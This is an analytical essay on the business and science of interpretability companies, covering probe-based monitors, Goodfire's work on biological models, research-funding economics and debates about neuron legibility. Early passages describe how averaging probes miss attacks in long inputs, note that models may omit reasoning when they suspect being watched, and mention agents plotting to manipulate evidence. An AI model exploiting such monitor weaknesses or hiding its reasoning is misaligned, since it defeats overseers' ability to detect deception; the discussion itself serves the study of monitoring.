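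Josh Engels, a co-author of the sparse-probing study, writes in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that people should use a language model for classification "most of the time." He makes exceptions when cost or speed matters, when the model's statements about itself can't be trusted, and when prompting doesn't bring out relevant knowledge the model has. Low cost is the easiest advantage of probes to sell, but a competitor's probe is just as cheap. The last two cases offer more to a company with real expertise.

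Interpretability companies can reply that building the classifier is not the hard part, and that research is valuable because it finds out when a probe will fail and what to probe for. There is good evidence for the first claim. When Google DeepMind's researchers tested standard probes that average over a whole text, the probes missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Averaging can hide an attack in a long text. If ten suspicious tokens each score 1 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.1 for a message of 100 tokens but only 0.0001 for one of 100,000. A customer who tested the monitor only on short messages would not have discovered this problem.

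The researchers' remedy was a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average. But one alarming word in a chemistry student's question may then cause a false alarm. Choosing between the two methods requires knowledge of both the probe and the customer's traffic, and a research company may be better able to choose than the customer's own engineers.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting anything the model uses, as Bau Lab warns in its interpretability *Tutorial*. *Probing Is Not Enough a Validity Audit for Any Probe* cites a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The probe detected this with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

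Whether this matters depends on the product. Rakuten needs to know whether a string is an address, and it makes no difference how the sidecar uses that information. A company that monitors an agent for deception has more reason to worry, because if the probe depends on a side effect of deception, the next version of the model may deceive without that side effect. Checking for this requires experiments that change the model's activations, which is the kind of work interpretability researchers do.

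The second claim, that research finds what to probe for, is plausible but has less evidence. People can label known problems, such as phone numbers or edited tests, but not problems they haven't thought of. An SAE finds features without labels, so it might reveal those problems. Goodfire makes this argument for clients with many specialised rules and too little data for each. It also reports that the features behind Rakuten's detector were very interpretable, but it did not publish those results with the study. Rakuten also knew from the start that it was looking for personal information.

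Even when research improves a monitor, the company that paid for it may not keep the benefit. Google DeepMind published its remedy for long inputs, and any monitoring company can now use it. This is spillover, the part of a research result's value that goes to people who didn't pay for it. A company can keep some results secret, but buyers who can't check a monitor's quality need a reason to trust it, and published research is one of the few available. A company that publishes still keeps a head start and the staff who know which methods failed.

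Demand for these skills will also depend on how openly models reveal their intentions in writing. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, told Inc. Russia that a model's written reasoning is the most reliable sign of trouble. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that models can be selective about what they write down when they suspect they are being watched, and that Anthropic already uses probes as safeguards. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that only read text will miss more, and customers will have a stronger reason to pay for access to the activations. The agents in the July 2026 break-in that Inc. Russia describes were still writing down their plans to manipulate the evidence.

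## Scientific models: when the finding is the product

Prompting, the cheapest alternative to most interpretability products, doesn't work on a model of DNA. The model's inputs and outputs are only strings of A, C, G and T, so nobody can ask it to explain a prediction or behave differently, and even a biologist can tell little from its output at a glance. Some scientific models also predict better than established methods, so they may have learned something that no person knows. An explanation of what they learned could be worth money even if the models never changed.

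Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) makes this argument and adds a more practical one. Scientific models learn shortcuts and memorised patterns along with real mechanisms, and a hospital or drug company has to know which of them produced a result. Access to these models is also often easier to get, because some research institutes release their weights and a start-up that can't explain its own model has good reason to let outside researchers study it.

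A finding's value depends on the evidence for it, which can reach three levels. The first is rediscovery, in which a model's features match something scientists already knew. This shows that the method works, but not that it can find anything new. The second is a new hypothesis, a relationship inferred from the model's internals that nobody has yet established. The third is independent confirmation, in which people without a stake in the result test it on new data or in a laboratory and get the same answer.

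### Evo 2 and known biology

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model learned to predict the next DNA letter by training on more than 9 trillion letters from genomes across all domains of life. Goodfire studied the version with 7 billion weights, which has 32 layers.

According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. For each letter of DNA, the SAE turns 4,096 activations into the strengths of 32,768 features. It limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their strengths. If the limit is an average of 10 features per letter, the SAE keeps the 10,000 largest strengths in a batch of 1,000 letters and sets the rest to zero, so a complicated stretch of DNA can use more than 10 features per letter.

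The features then needed names, but nobody can label a feature by reading raw DNA. The researchers therefore started from concepts that biologists had already mapped. Mukherjee, in a blog post on the technique, describes how they averaged the feature strengths over DNA that codes for proteins, did the same for DNA that doesn't, and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose that three features average (5, 4, 1) in coding DNA and (5, 0, 1) elsewhere:

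(5, 4, 1) − (5, 0, 1) = (0, 4, 0)

The first feature activates strongly everywhere, perhaps because it responds to bacterial DNA in general, and the subtraction removes it. The second is the candidate for "coding DNA." In the real search, the researchers kept the ten or so features with the largest differences.

They checked the candidates with a version of the F1 score that researchers had developed for proteins. It measures precision by position and recall by region. If a feature activates at 100 positions and 80 of them lie inside known genes, its precision is 0.8. If those 80 positions fall in 6 of the 10 genes present, its recall is 0.6, and the F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69. A feature can therefore score well even if it responds to only part of each gene.

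Goodfire found features for coding regions, the RNA molecules that help build proteins, and the spirals and sheets that proteins fold into. Another feature responded to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays such features across 100 bacterial genomes. It describes many of their F1 scores as "very high," but neither that description nor Goodfire's announcement gives a figure.

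Reticular, the protein start-up, did publish figures for a similar exercise. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on a protein model with 3 billion weights and compared the features with 476 concepts from a curated database. They found a feature with an F1 score above 0.5 for 233 of the concepts, or 49%. Two SAE designs each matched 233 concepts on this model, but only 72 and 95 on a model with 8 million weights. The size of the protein model therefore mattered far more than the choice of SAE, which is awkward for Reticular because its contribution is the SAE.

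In *LAMBDA*, outside researchers Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested one of the Evo 2 features, the prophage feature, on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best existing tool, geNomad, scored about 0.79. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes and produced noise in others. This is a respectable result for a feature that the SAE found without labels, but a microbiologist looking for prophages would still do better with geNomad.

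In the April 2025 funding announcement, reproduced in Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, but he doesn't name one. The search described above starts from a known concept, so it can't produce a novel one. The published features are rediscoveries, and Lindsey and colleagues have independently confirmed part of one.

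Evo 2 has passed laboratory tests, but they did not test Goodfire's features. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update marking the model's publication in *Nature*, reports that 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model multiplied and attacked the right bacteria. Arc got those designs by training the model further on related viruses, not by steering Goodfire's features. Goodfire described steering Evo 2 as showing only "early signs of life."

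### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The main evidence for a new discovery comes from Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a neuroscience company. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that circulate in blood, some of them released by dying cells. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but Prima Mente didn't know which signal it was using. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and needed to decide which were worth testing in the laboratory.

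Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, draws on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex. For testing, the researchers used data from 25 people in a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

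Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer to see what information it held. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. These results didn't show which information the disease classifier used, so Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

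That was a surprise because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. Goodfire then found that the activations for different lengths lay along a U-shaped curve. The curve changed shape around lengths with a known meaning, including 167 letters, which is the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool in a cell plus the short link to the next spool.

The researchers then tested whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements, far too many to fit a classifier on 81 people. They resampled the 81 people 100 times, selected the useful measurements each time, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 rounds. Their simple classifier was a logistic regression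 on those 11. They repeated the procedure for methylation and for estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 OPTIMA participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The 0.78 for fragment length comes from only 25 people, so one person can change it noticeably. If 12 of them had the disease, each patient would account for a twelfth of the AUROC, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap, so the test favours fragment length but doesn't show conclusively that it is better. On a Parkinson's dataset, the combined classifier did no better than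 chance (0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't detecting brain disease in general.

Resampling may not reveal a quirk in how the Oxford study collected its blood samples, because all 100 rounds draw on the same 81 people. The OPTIMA test guards against this, and Goodfire also ranked each person's measurements to reduce differences between batches. Goodfire still acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder rather than the disease.

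Interpreting the model may also have been unnecessary. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so someone could have borrowed the idea and run the same regression without Pleiades. Goodfire's best answer is that its team expected methylation to matter most and changed its priorities after studying the model. It calls this "hypothesis triage," a modest description that fits the evidence. A client with a small laboratory could still save a lot of money by testing the right idea first.

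The Alzheimer's result is therefore a new hypothesis with encouraging early support. The OPTIMA participants were new, but the collaborators who built the classifier also ran the test, so it isn't independent confirmation. Goodfire reported that laboratory validation and studies of larger groups were under way. Its sales page, *Life Sciences*, describes the result less carefully, as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind, and doesn't mention the 25 people or the width of the intervals.

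### Useful results without a discovery

Two other partnerships have published results, and neither depends on making a new scientific discovery. Goodfire and Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used Evo 2 to assess genetic variants, the small differences in DNA that sometimes cause disease. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, and for about 2 million of them it is not settled whether they cause disease. A patient with one of these can wait years for a diagnosis.

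Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a method that runs Evo 2 on the normal and altered sequences and gives the difference in activations to a probe. The probe separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar entries. Other probes estimate which known functions the variant disrupts, and a language model turns their results into a written explanation. A language model also graded the explanations for 154 well-understood variants. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the Evo 2 results.

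The accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that ClinVar already had, so they show that the system can rediscover known results. For the unsettled variants, it offers about 2 million hypotheses that nobody has yet tested in a laboratory, and the work was still under peer review when Goodfire described it. Goodfire also notes that these probes can reveal only known mechanisms. But a correct reading of one uncertain variant would be enough to help a doctor treat a patient, even without new biology, and such readings may be easier to sell than discoveries.

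Radical AI, which designs materials and tests them in robotic laboratories, was working with MatterGen, a model that turns random noise into a crystal structure through many small steps. It wanted MatterGen to produce better candidate materials. In Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, a probe reads the model's activations at each step and predicts the finished material's band gap, a property that matters for semiconductors. The system accepts a step that improves the predicted value and usually rejects one that makes it much worse.

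Before the change, about 6.5% of the generated materials had a band gap in the target range and were also stable, new and different from one another. Goodfire reports about 30% more successes, which would raise the yield from 65 to roughly 85 in every 1,000. These figures are based on calculated properties, not on measurements of materials Radical AI made. The explanation served only to improve Radical AI's generator, and nobody learned anything new about semiconductors from the probe, so the three levels of evidence hardly apply.

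### Who benefits from a finding

Product and research overlap most in the Prima Mente case, where the client needed to know what the model had learned and Goodfire's researchers wanted to find out. But even there, the overlap ends once there is a hypothesis. Confirming it requires new patients and laboratory work, which the client controls, while the interpretability company can announce a discovery and look for its next customer.

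Goodfire has not stated who owns the Alzheimer's finding. Under its standard terms, Goodfire would own the analysis, but Prima Mente may have negotiated different terms. Ownership may not be worth much without the means to use the finding. The simple classifier needs only 11 measurements, so anyone with suitable blood data could build a similar one without Pleiades or Goodfire's software. Most of the remaining value lies in turning the finding into an approved test or a drug, and Prima Mente has a laboratory and runs clinical trials. GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reports that Prima Mente also hopes to design treatments itself.

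To share in that value, an interpretability company would need a royalty or a stake in the eventual product. The only such arrangement on record benefits the client. When Goodfire announced its collaboration with Mayo Clinic in September 2025, it disclosed, without giving terms, that the hospital group "has a financial interest in the technology" and might receive revenue from it.

All four of Goodfire's scientific partners allowed it to publish. The Alzheimer's and materials studies list researchers from both Goodfire and its partners, the variant predictions are free to use, and the SAE can be downloaded from Hugging Face as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. These cases may overstate how permissive the field is, because an engagement that found nothing, or a client that insisted on secrecy, would leave no public record.

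Openness also helps people who pay nothing. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes how a separate group started from Goodfire's choice of layer 26 and trained its own SAEs. University researchers also compete directly. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) applies SAEs to a protein model, also to learn biology from it.

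Reticular had less to protect. It released its code, data and trained models, and according to Y Combinator's launch notice, it offered partners control over protein designs more than discoveries. In the main demonstration, Parsan and colleagues increased the water-exposed surface of a predicted protein by 31.5% by steering one feature. They acknowledged that a simple probe might have done the same, and the result was a computer prediction that still needed a laboratory test. Leap Labs sells only the findings from its Discovery Engine, so it faces the same problem as Goodfire once the client has the finding.

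### Lessons for language models

Most of the methods were used on language models first and then applied to biology. Goodfire adapted the SAEs it had built for Llama, and Reticular told prospective partners that progress in steering models like Claude would carry over to proteins. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire's staff described using the same tools for genomics, medical imaging and materials. Sharing tools saves money, but a finding about DNA still may not hold for language.

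The best example of this work informing fundamental research is Goodfire's study of how Evo 2 represents the relationships between species. Goodfire took random stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 kinds of bacteria, averaged the activations for each kind, and looked for a part of the activations where closely related species lay close together. With ten dimensions, the distances between species had a correlation of 0.98 with evolutionary distance, and about 0.9 for groups of species left out of the fitting. The species lay along a curved surface, much as some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

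Biologists already had a family tree to check this against, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of the distance between concepts such as honesty and tact. Interpretability methods can therefore be tested on scientific models against known answers. Goodfire concluded that SAEs capture such curved structures poorly, which also matters for language models because they contain similar ones. Yang reports in *Scaling a Model in a Month* that Anthropic, a language-model developer, highlighted the Reticular study in its July 2025 interpretability updates.

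Researchers learn more about methods than about model behaviour from studying scientific models. Evo 2 has no instructions to disobey or user to deceive, so studying it gives them little practice with the problems that worry buyers of language-model monitors. Goodfire's boldest claim about language models is Cammarata's argument that most of their neurons are already legible. He reached it outside the work on scientific models, after many months of studying image and language models, according to his own account, which Zvi quotes.

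## Dividing staff and compute between client work and open-ended research

Cammarata spent many months studying neurons, with no announced client, and Goodfire published the results openly. He could have spent that time on paid client work. A company chooses open-ended research for what it may explain, with no customer or product specified in advance, and usually gives up earlier income to fund it. Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s, and the standard theory predicts that companies will do too little open-ended research.

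### Why companies underfund open-ended research

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson set out the main reason companies turn down basic research that would be worth its cost to society. A company weighs the cost of research against what it expects to earn, but much of the benefit of basic research spills over to others. The results may be useful in an industry the company doesn't belong to, or only as a starting point for more research, and patents give little protection in either case. Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to do the most basic research, because they are the most likely to have a use for the results.

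In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling knowledge. Buyers can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and have no need to pay for it afterwards. An interpretability company that has worked out why a client's model fails faces this problem, which is a good reason to charge for the work regardless of the result. Arrow also expected companies to avoid research because it is risky and they can't fully insure against failure, since insurance would give them less reason to try to succeed.

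Arrow noted that knowledge also leaves a company when its employees change jobs. Goodfire has gained from such moves. Cammarata had helped develop the ideas he now disputes at his previous employer, OpenAI, and Ho told Sequoia Capital that Lee Sharkey, who led early work on SAEs for language models at Apollo Research, had since joined Goodfire.

*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, presents evidence that large companies withdrew from science between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less, and the value that investors placed on scientific research fell, while the value of patents held steady. Science was still useful for invention, so the economists concluded that companies had less to gain from doing it themselves. This leaves an opening for Goodfire, because clients can hire Goodfire's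 researchers for a project instead of building their own team. But Goodfire faces the same incentives as the large companies and has far less money.

### The value of a researcher-month

Suppose that a researcher can spend a month on a contract that pays $80,000, or on an open-ended project with a 2% chance of producing a method worth $5 million. The figures are invented, but at that rate a $1 million engagement would occupy one researcher for about a year. On average, the project is worth more than the contract:

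0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

If the company captures only half of that value, the research is worth $50,000 to it, so it takes the contract. The research would pay better only if the company kept more than 80% of the method's value. A donor who cared about everyone who benefits would choose the research, assuming the contract is worth no more to the client than its price.

The average also doesn't show how often such projects fail. A company that spends 12 researcher-months a year on them has a 78% chance of finding nothing that year. With 100 researcher-months, the chance falls to 13%. A small company may run out of money before it has a success, so it needs investors who will wait years for a return.

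Patient investors also place a higher value on a distant payoff. If the $50,000 arrives after three years and investors want 25% a year, it is worth $25,600 today. If they will accept 5%, it is worth about $43,200. Patience alone doesn't beat the contract, but research can bring other benefits. Some researchers will join a company, or stay for less money, because they can pursue their own questions. Published results also help persuade clients that the company knows what it is doing. Suppose that each of these benefits is worth $20,000 for every month of research:

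| Value to the company today | Investors want 25% a year | Investors want 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the method's expected value | $25,600 | $43,200 |
| Recruitment | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reputation | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total for the research | $65,600 | $83,200 |
| Contract | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The company with patient investors now chooses the research, which is worth only $3,200 more to it than the contract. This choice could easily change because a company usually has to publish to gain a reputation, and competitors can copy what it publishes. If publishing reduced the company's share of the method from half to 30%, the research total would fall to about $65,900 and the company would go back to the contract.

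### Rewarding work that nobody can measure

A company that decides to fund research still has to get its staff to do it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort between a task their employer can measure and one it can't. Managers can judge client work by deadlines, invoices and customer complaints, but open-ended research has none of these. A project with a 2% chance of success will probably fail even if the researcher does everything right, so a manager can't easily tell a bad researcher from an unlucky one. If the company pays bonuses for client work, its researchers will shift their time to it.

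In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measurable task is proportional to:

B₁ − kB₂

A bonus for client work makes sense only if B₁ − kB₂ is positive, where B₁ is what an extra hour of client work is worth to the company, B₂ is what an extra hour of research is worth, and k is the number of research hours lost for each hour of client work the bonus attracts. The contract is worth $500 an hour. Research is worth $520 an hour to the company with patient investors and $410 to the one with impatient investors. If each hour of client work displaces one hour of research (k = 1), the result is $90 for the impatient company, so some bonus makes sense. For the patient company it is −$20, so that company should pay no bonus and has to rely on a fixed salary and on researchers who want to do the research anyway.

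Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another. An interpretability company could reward some employees for client work and pay others a fixed salary to do research. But researchers who never meet a client may not hear about problems worth studying.

### How Goodfire combines the two

Goodfire has not published how many of its employees work for clients or how it divides its compute, and the smaller companies reveal even less. Goodfire's job titles suggest some separation, since its forward-deployed research engineers work on clients' models, but its author lists suggest that senior staff do both kinds of work. Goodfire's blog names McGrath as an author of the January 2025 release of the SAEs behind Ember. He also wrote its February 2026 essay on intentional design, the plan to use interpretability to choose what a model learns,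 which Goodfire calls a "long-term north star." He is also one of Cammarata's co-authors on a later neuron paper. Author lists don't show how people divide their time. But if the same few people lead both kinds of work, they can learn about clients' problems quickly, though urgent client work can also take time away from their research.

Work on a detector for Rakuten, a client, raised the research question of which kind of probe works best when the data changes from synthetic to real. Clients tend to bring problems like this one, with a known target and a model already in use. Few would pay for research into more basic questions, such as whether the field has misunderstood what a neuron is.

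Tools have moved in both directions between research and sales. Silico began as an internal tool, while Ember's technology was first released as a research demonstration. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop interface for finding and changing features in a small Llama model, and Goodfire later sold similar controls through Ember. A note added in February 2026 describes the demonstration and Goodfire's SAE API as deprecated, so Ember customers' old API keys may not work.

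Computing power is easier to share between client work and research than researchers' time is. A processor can run a client's experiment by day and a research job at night, but a researcher who leaves a project for a month needs time to get back into it. Goodfire's system for recording activations from very large models can serve both kinds of work, so even the company might struggle to say how much of the system's cost belongs to research.

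Goodfire announced a fellowship programme for interpretability research in October 2025, and its staff gave guest lectures at Stanford that autumn. Both take staff time now and may help the company recruit later. Fellowships are usually fixed-term, so a company can try out a researcher and an idea without committing to either. They suit projects that can produce a paper in a few months better than projects like Cammarata's, which began with doubts about results he had published years earlier.

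### Cammarata's argument about neurons

Some neurons, the individual units in a model's network, seem to respond to unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they rarely appear together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a popular way to separate these concepts. Ho told Sequoia Capital that "understanding and mostly resolving superposition" was one of the field's key achievements.

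In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for these examples. He re-examined the cat and car neuron and concluded that it responds to V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it.

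Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had presented as an example of superposition. A car feature in the circuit appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the model were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to read that combination back out, but Cammarata reports that none do.

His alternative is "recursive generalization," in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then expands to related ones during training. One language-model neuron responded to "iy," then to "diy," and eventually to "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated patterns.

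The strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest models covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, those models should have packed the most unrelated things together. Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable, but the results could have contradicted him.

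### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures for language models received the most attention, and they are harder to interpret. The low starting point comes from the 2023 project that Cammarata began at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then scored how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's activity. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons:

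5,203 / 307,200 ≈ 1.7%

Even this figure depends on the cut-off. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, with a score of at least 0.8. A low score could also mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron poorly, since its explanations were worse than those people wrote.

Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he examined 500 random neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In the Qwen3-32B audits behind his 90% estimate, about 7% of neuron poles had two related functions and 2–4% remained unexplained.

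| Model and year | Units examined | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half of the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job | About 90% |

Most of the increase, from 1.7% to 70%, happened on the same model, so it can't be due to newer models. Better tools and an easier test each account for some of it, but nobody has published figures that separate the two. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test because a short explanation doesn't predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. With 500 randomly chosen neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way.

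The 70% and 90% figures are for different models and different units. A neuron can respond to ships at its positive pole and to tax law at its negative pole, so each pole can represent a single concept even when the whole neuron does not. If 90% of poles pass and a neuron's two poles pass independently, both poles pass in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata warns that the overall score depends on how many weak activations he includes. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. His tools also make mistakes, such as counting some of this neuron's activations as unrelated because one tool checked only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat." He writes that he removed the score from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

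### Tests and objections

In November 2026, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly check the 90% figure. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss (the error in its predictions) rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. A majority of neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic."

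AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test helps catch descriptions that merely sound right, but using random text makes it fairly easy to pass. Few random passages mention Colorado, so describing a Colorado neuron as "American places" might work almost as well as describing it as "Colorado".

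In a harder test, researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that descriptions are most precise there.

The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Processing that corpus would have cost about $1,000 at Cerebras' 2025 price for a small Llama model. Goodfire probably spent far more on staff and the agents' experiments, though it hasn't published the amount.

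Nanda remains unconvinced of the larger claim. He found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability," according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic. The cat and car neuron shows why this is hard to settle. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. "V shapes" is a good short description, but an engineer can't tell from this neuron whether the model has recognised a cat.

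*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several tests for whether a neuron has a single meaning, and that the same neuron can pass one and fail another. For example, a neuron may respond to a coherent set of inputs without playing a single role in the model's computation. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and is sympathetic to Cammarata, gives an invented example in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces them all. But a clever person can find a link between almost any four things, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to other inputs.

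Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his concern that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A list of what each neuron means can't rule this out, so researchers would also need to understand the combinations. In passages that Zvi quotes, Cammarata replies that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the work gets easier as researchers explain more of them. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that conclusion "highly speculative."

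### What Goodfire gained

Goodfire gained a reputation from the essay before anyone could know whether it was right. Zvi quotes an observer who saw OpenAI employees from outside interpretability celebrating it while interpretability researchers called it "fine." The less expert readers may be more valuable commercially, because they include employees of OpenAI, which explored buying Goodfire and, a month later, agreed to let Goodfire examine its internal models. There is no evidence on record that the essay influenced either decision.

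It is less clear that Goodfire can keep the method's value for itself. If engineers can read neurons directly, Goodfire no longer has to train an SAE for every new model, which would make each engagement cheaper. But every competitor and in-house team can make the same saving, and clients may decide they need fewer specialists. The better Cammarata's argument holds up, the more these other groups will benefit.

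Other researchers were already reconsidering neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded the nonprofit Transluce. Cammarata went further, particularly on image models, but the field would probably have reconsidered neurons without Goodfire.

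The essay shows that Goodfire will publish research that contradicts the theory behind its first product, Ember. Publishing it did Goodfire little harm, because the company had deprecated the SAE interface eight months earlier. If Goodfire had still depended on Ember, it would have had a reason to assign Cammarata to client work instead.

### Tilde's changes of direction

Tilde appears to have moved from applying SAEs to studying how to build and train models. The reason may be that it found too few customers for its SAE pipeline, or that its researchers pursued their questions about how models learn.

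The two companies might respond differently to an unexpected result, for the reason Nelson gives. Goodfire sells to several kinds of customer, so it could use a discovery about neurons in several ways. A discovery about training is of little use in an SAE pipeline, and a small company may have to change its business to profit from it.

Research on training also has an advantage under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, because a manager can measure more of its results. A better optimiser reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, which lowers the next training bill. An explanation of what a neuron does produces no comparable saving to measure, so a company with little money has a reason to prefer the optimiser even if the explanation would be worth more to the field.

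## Training models with interpretability signals

Goodfire hopes that intentional design, its plan to choose what a model learns, will make progress in interpretability as easy to measure as progress in optimisers. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay published by Goodfire, McGrath argues that the plan gives the field a clear test: whether its tools can make training produce the desired result. Intentional design is Goodfire's most disputed idea, because training a model against a tool for inspecting it may ruin the tool.

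### Choosing what a model learns

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train it again. McGrath wants engineers to see what an example would teach the model before the model learns it.

He uses a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates how strongly the text would affect each SAE feature:

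score for feature i = average over the text of fᵢ(g · dᵢ)

As before, dᵢ is the feature's pattern and fᵢ is its strength. The new term, g, is the direction in which training would push the activations. Suppose that at one word g is (1, 2, 0). The arithmetic feature has the pattern (1, 0, 1) and a strength of 3, and the pirate feature has the pattern (0, 1, 1) and a strength of 2:

Arithmetic: 3 × (1 + 0 + 0) = 3

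Pirate talk: 2 × (0 + 2 + 0) = 4

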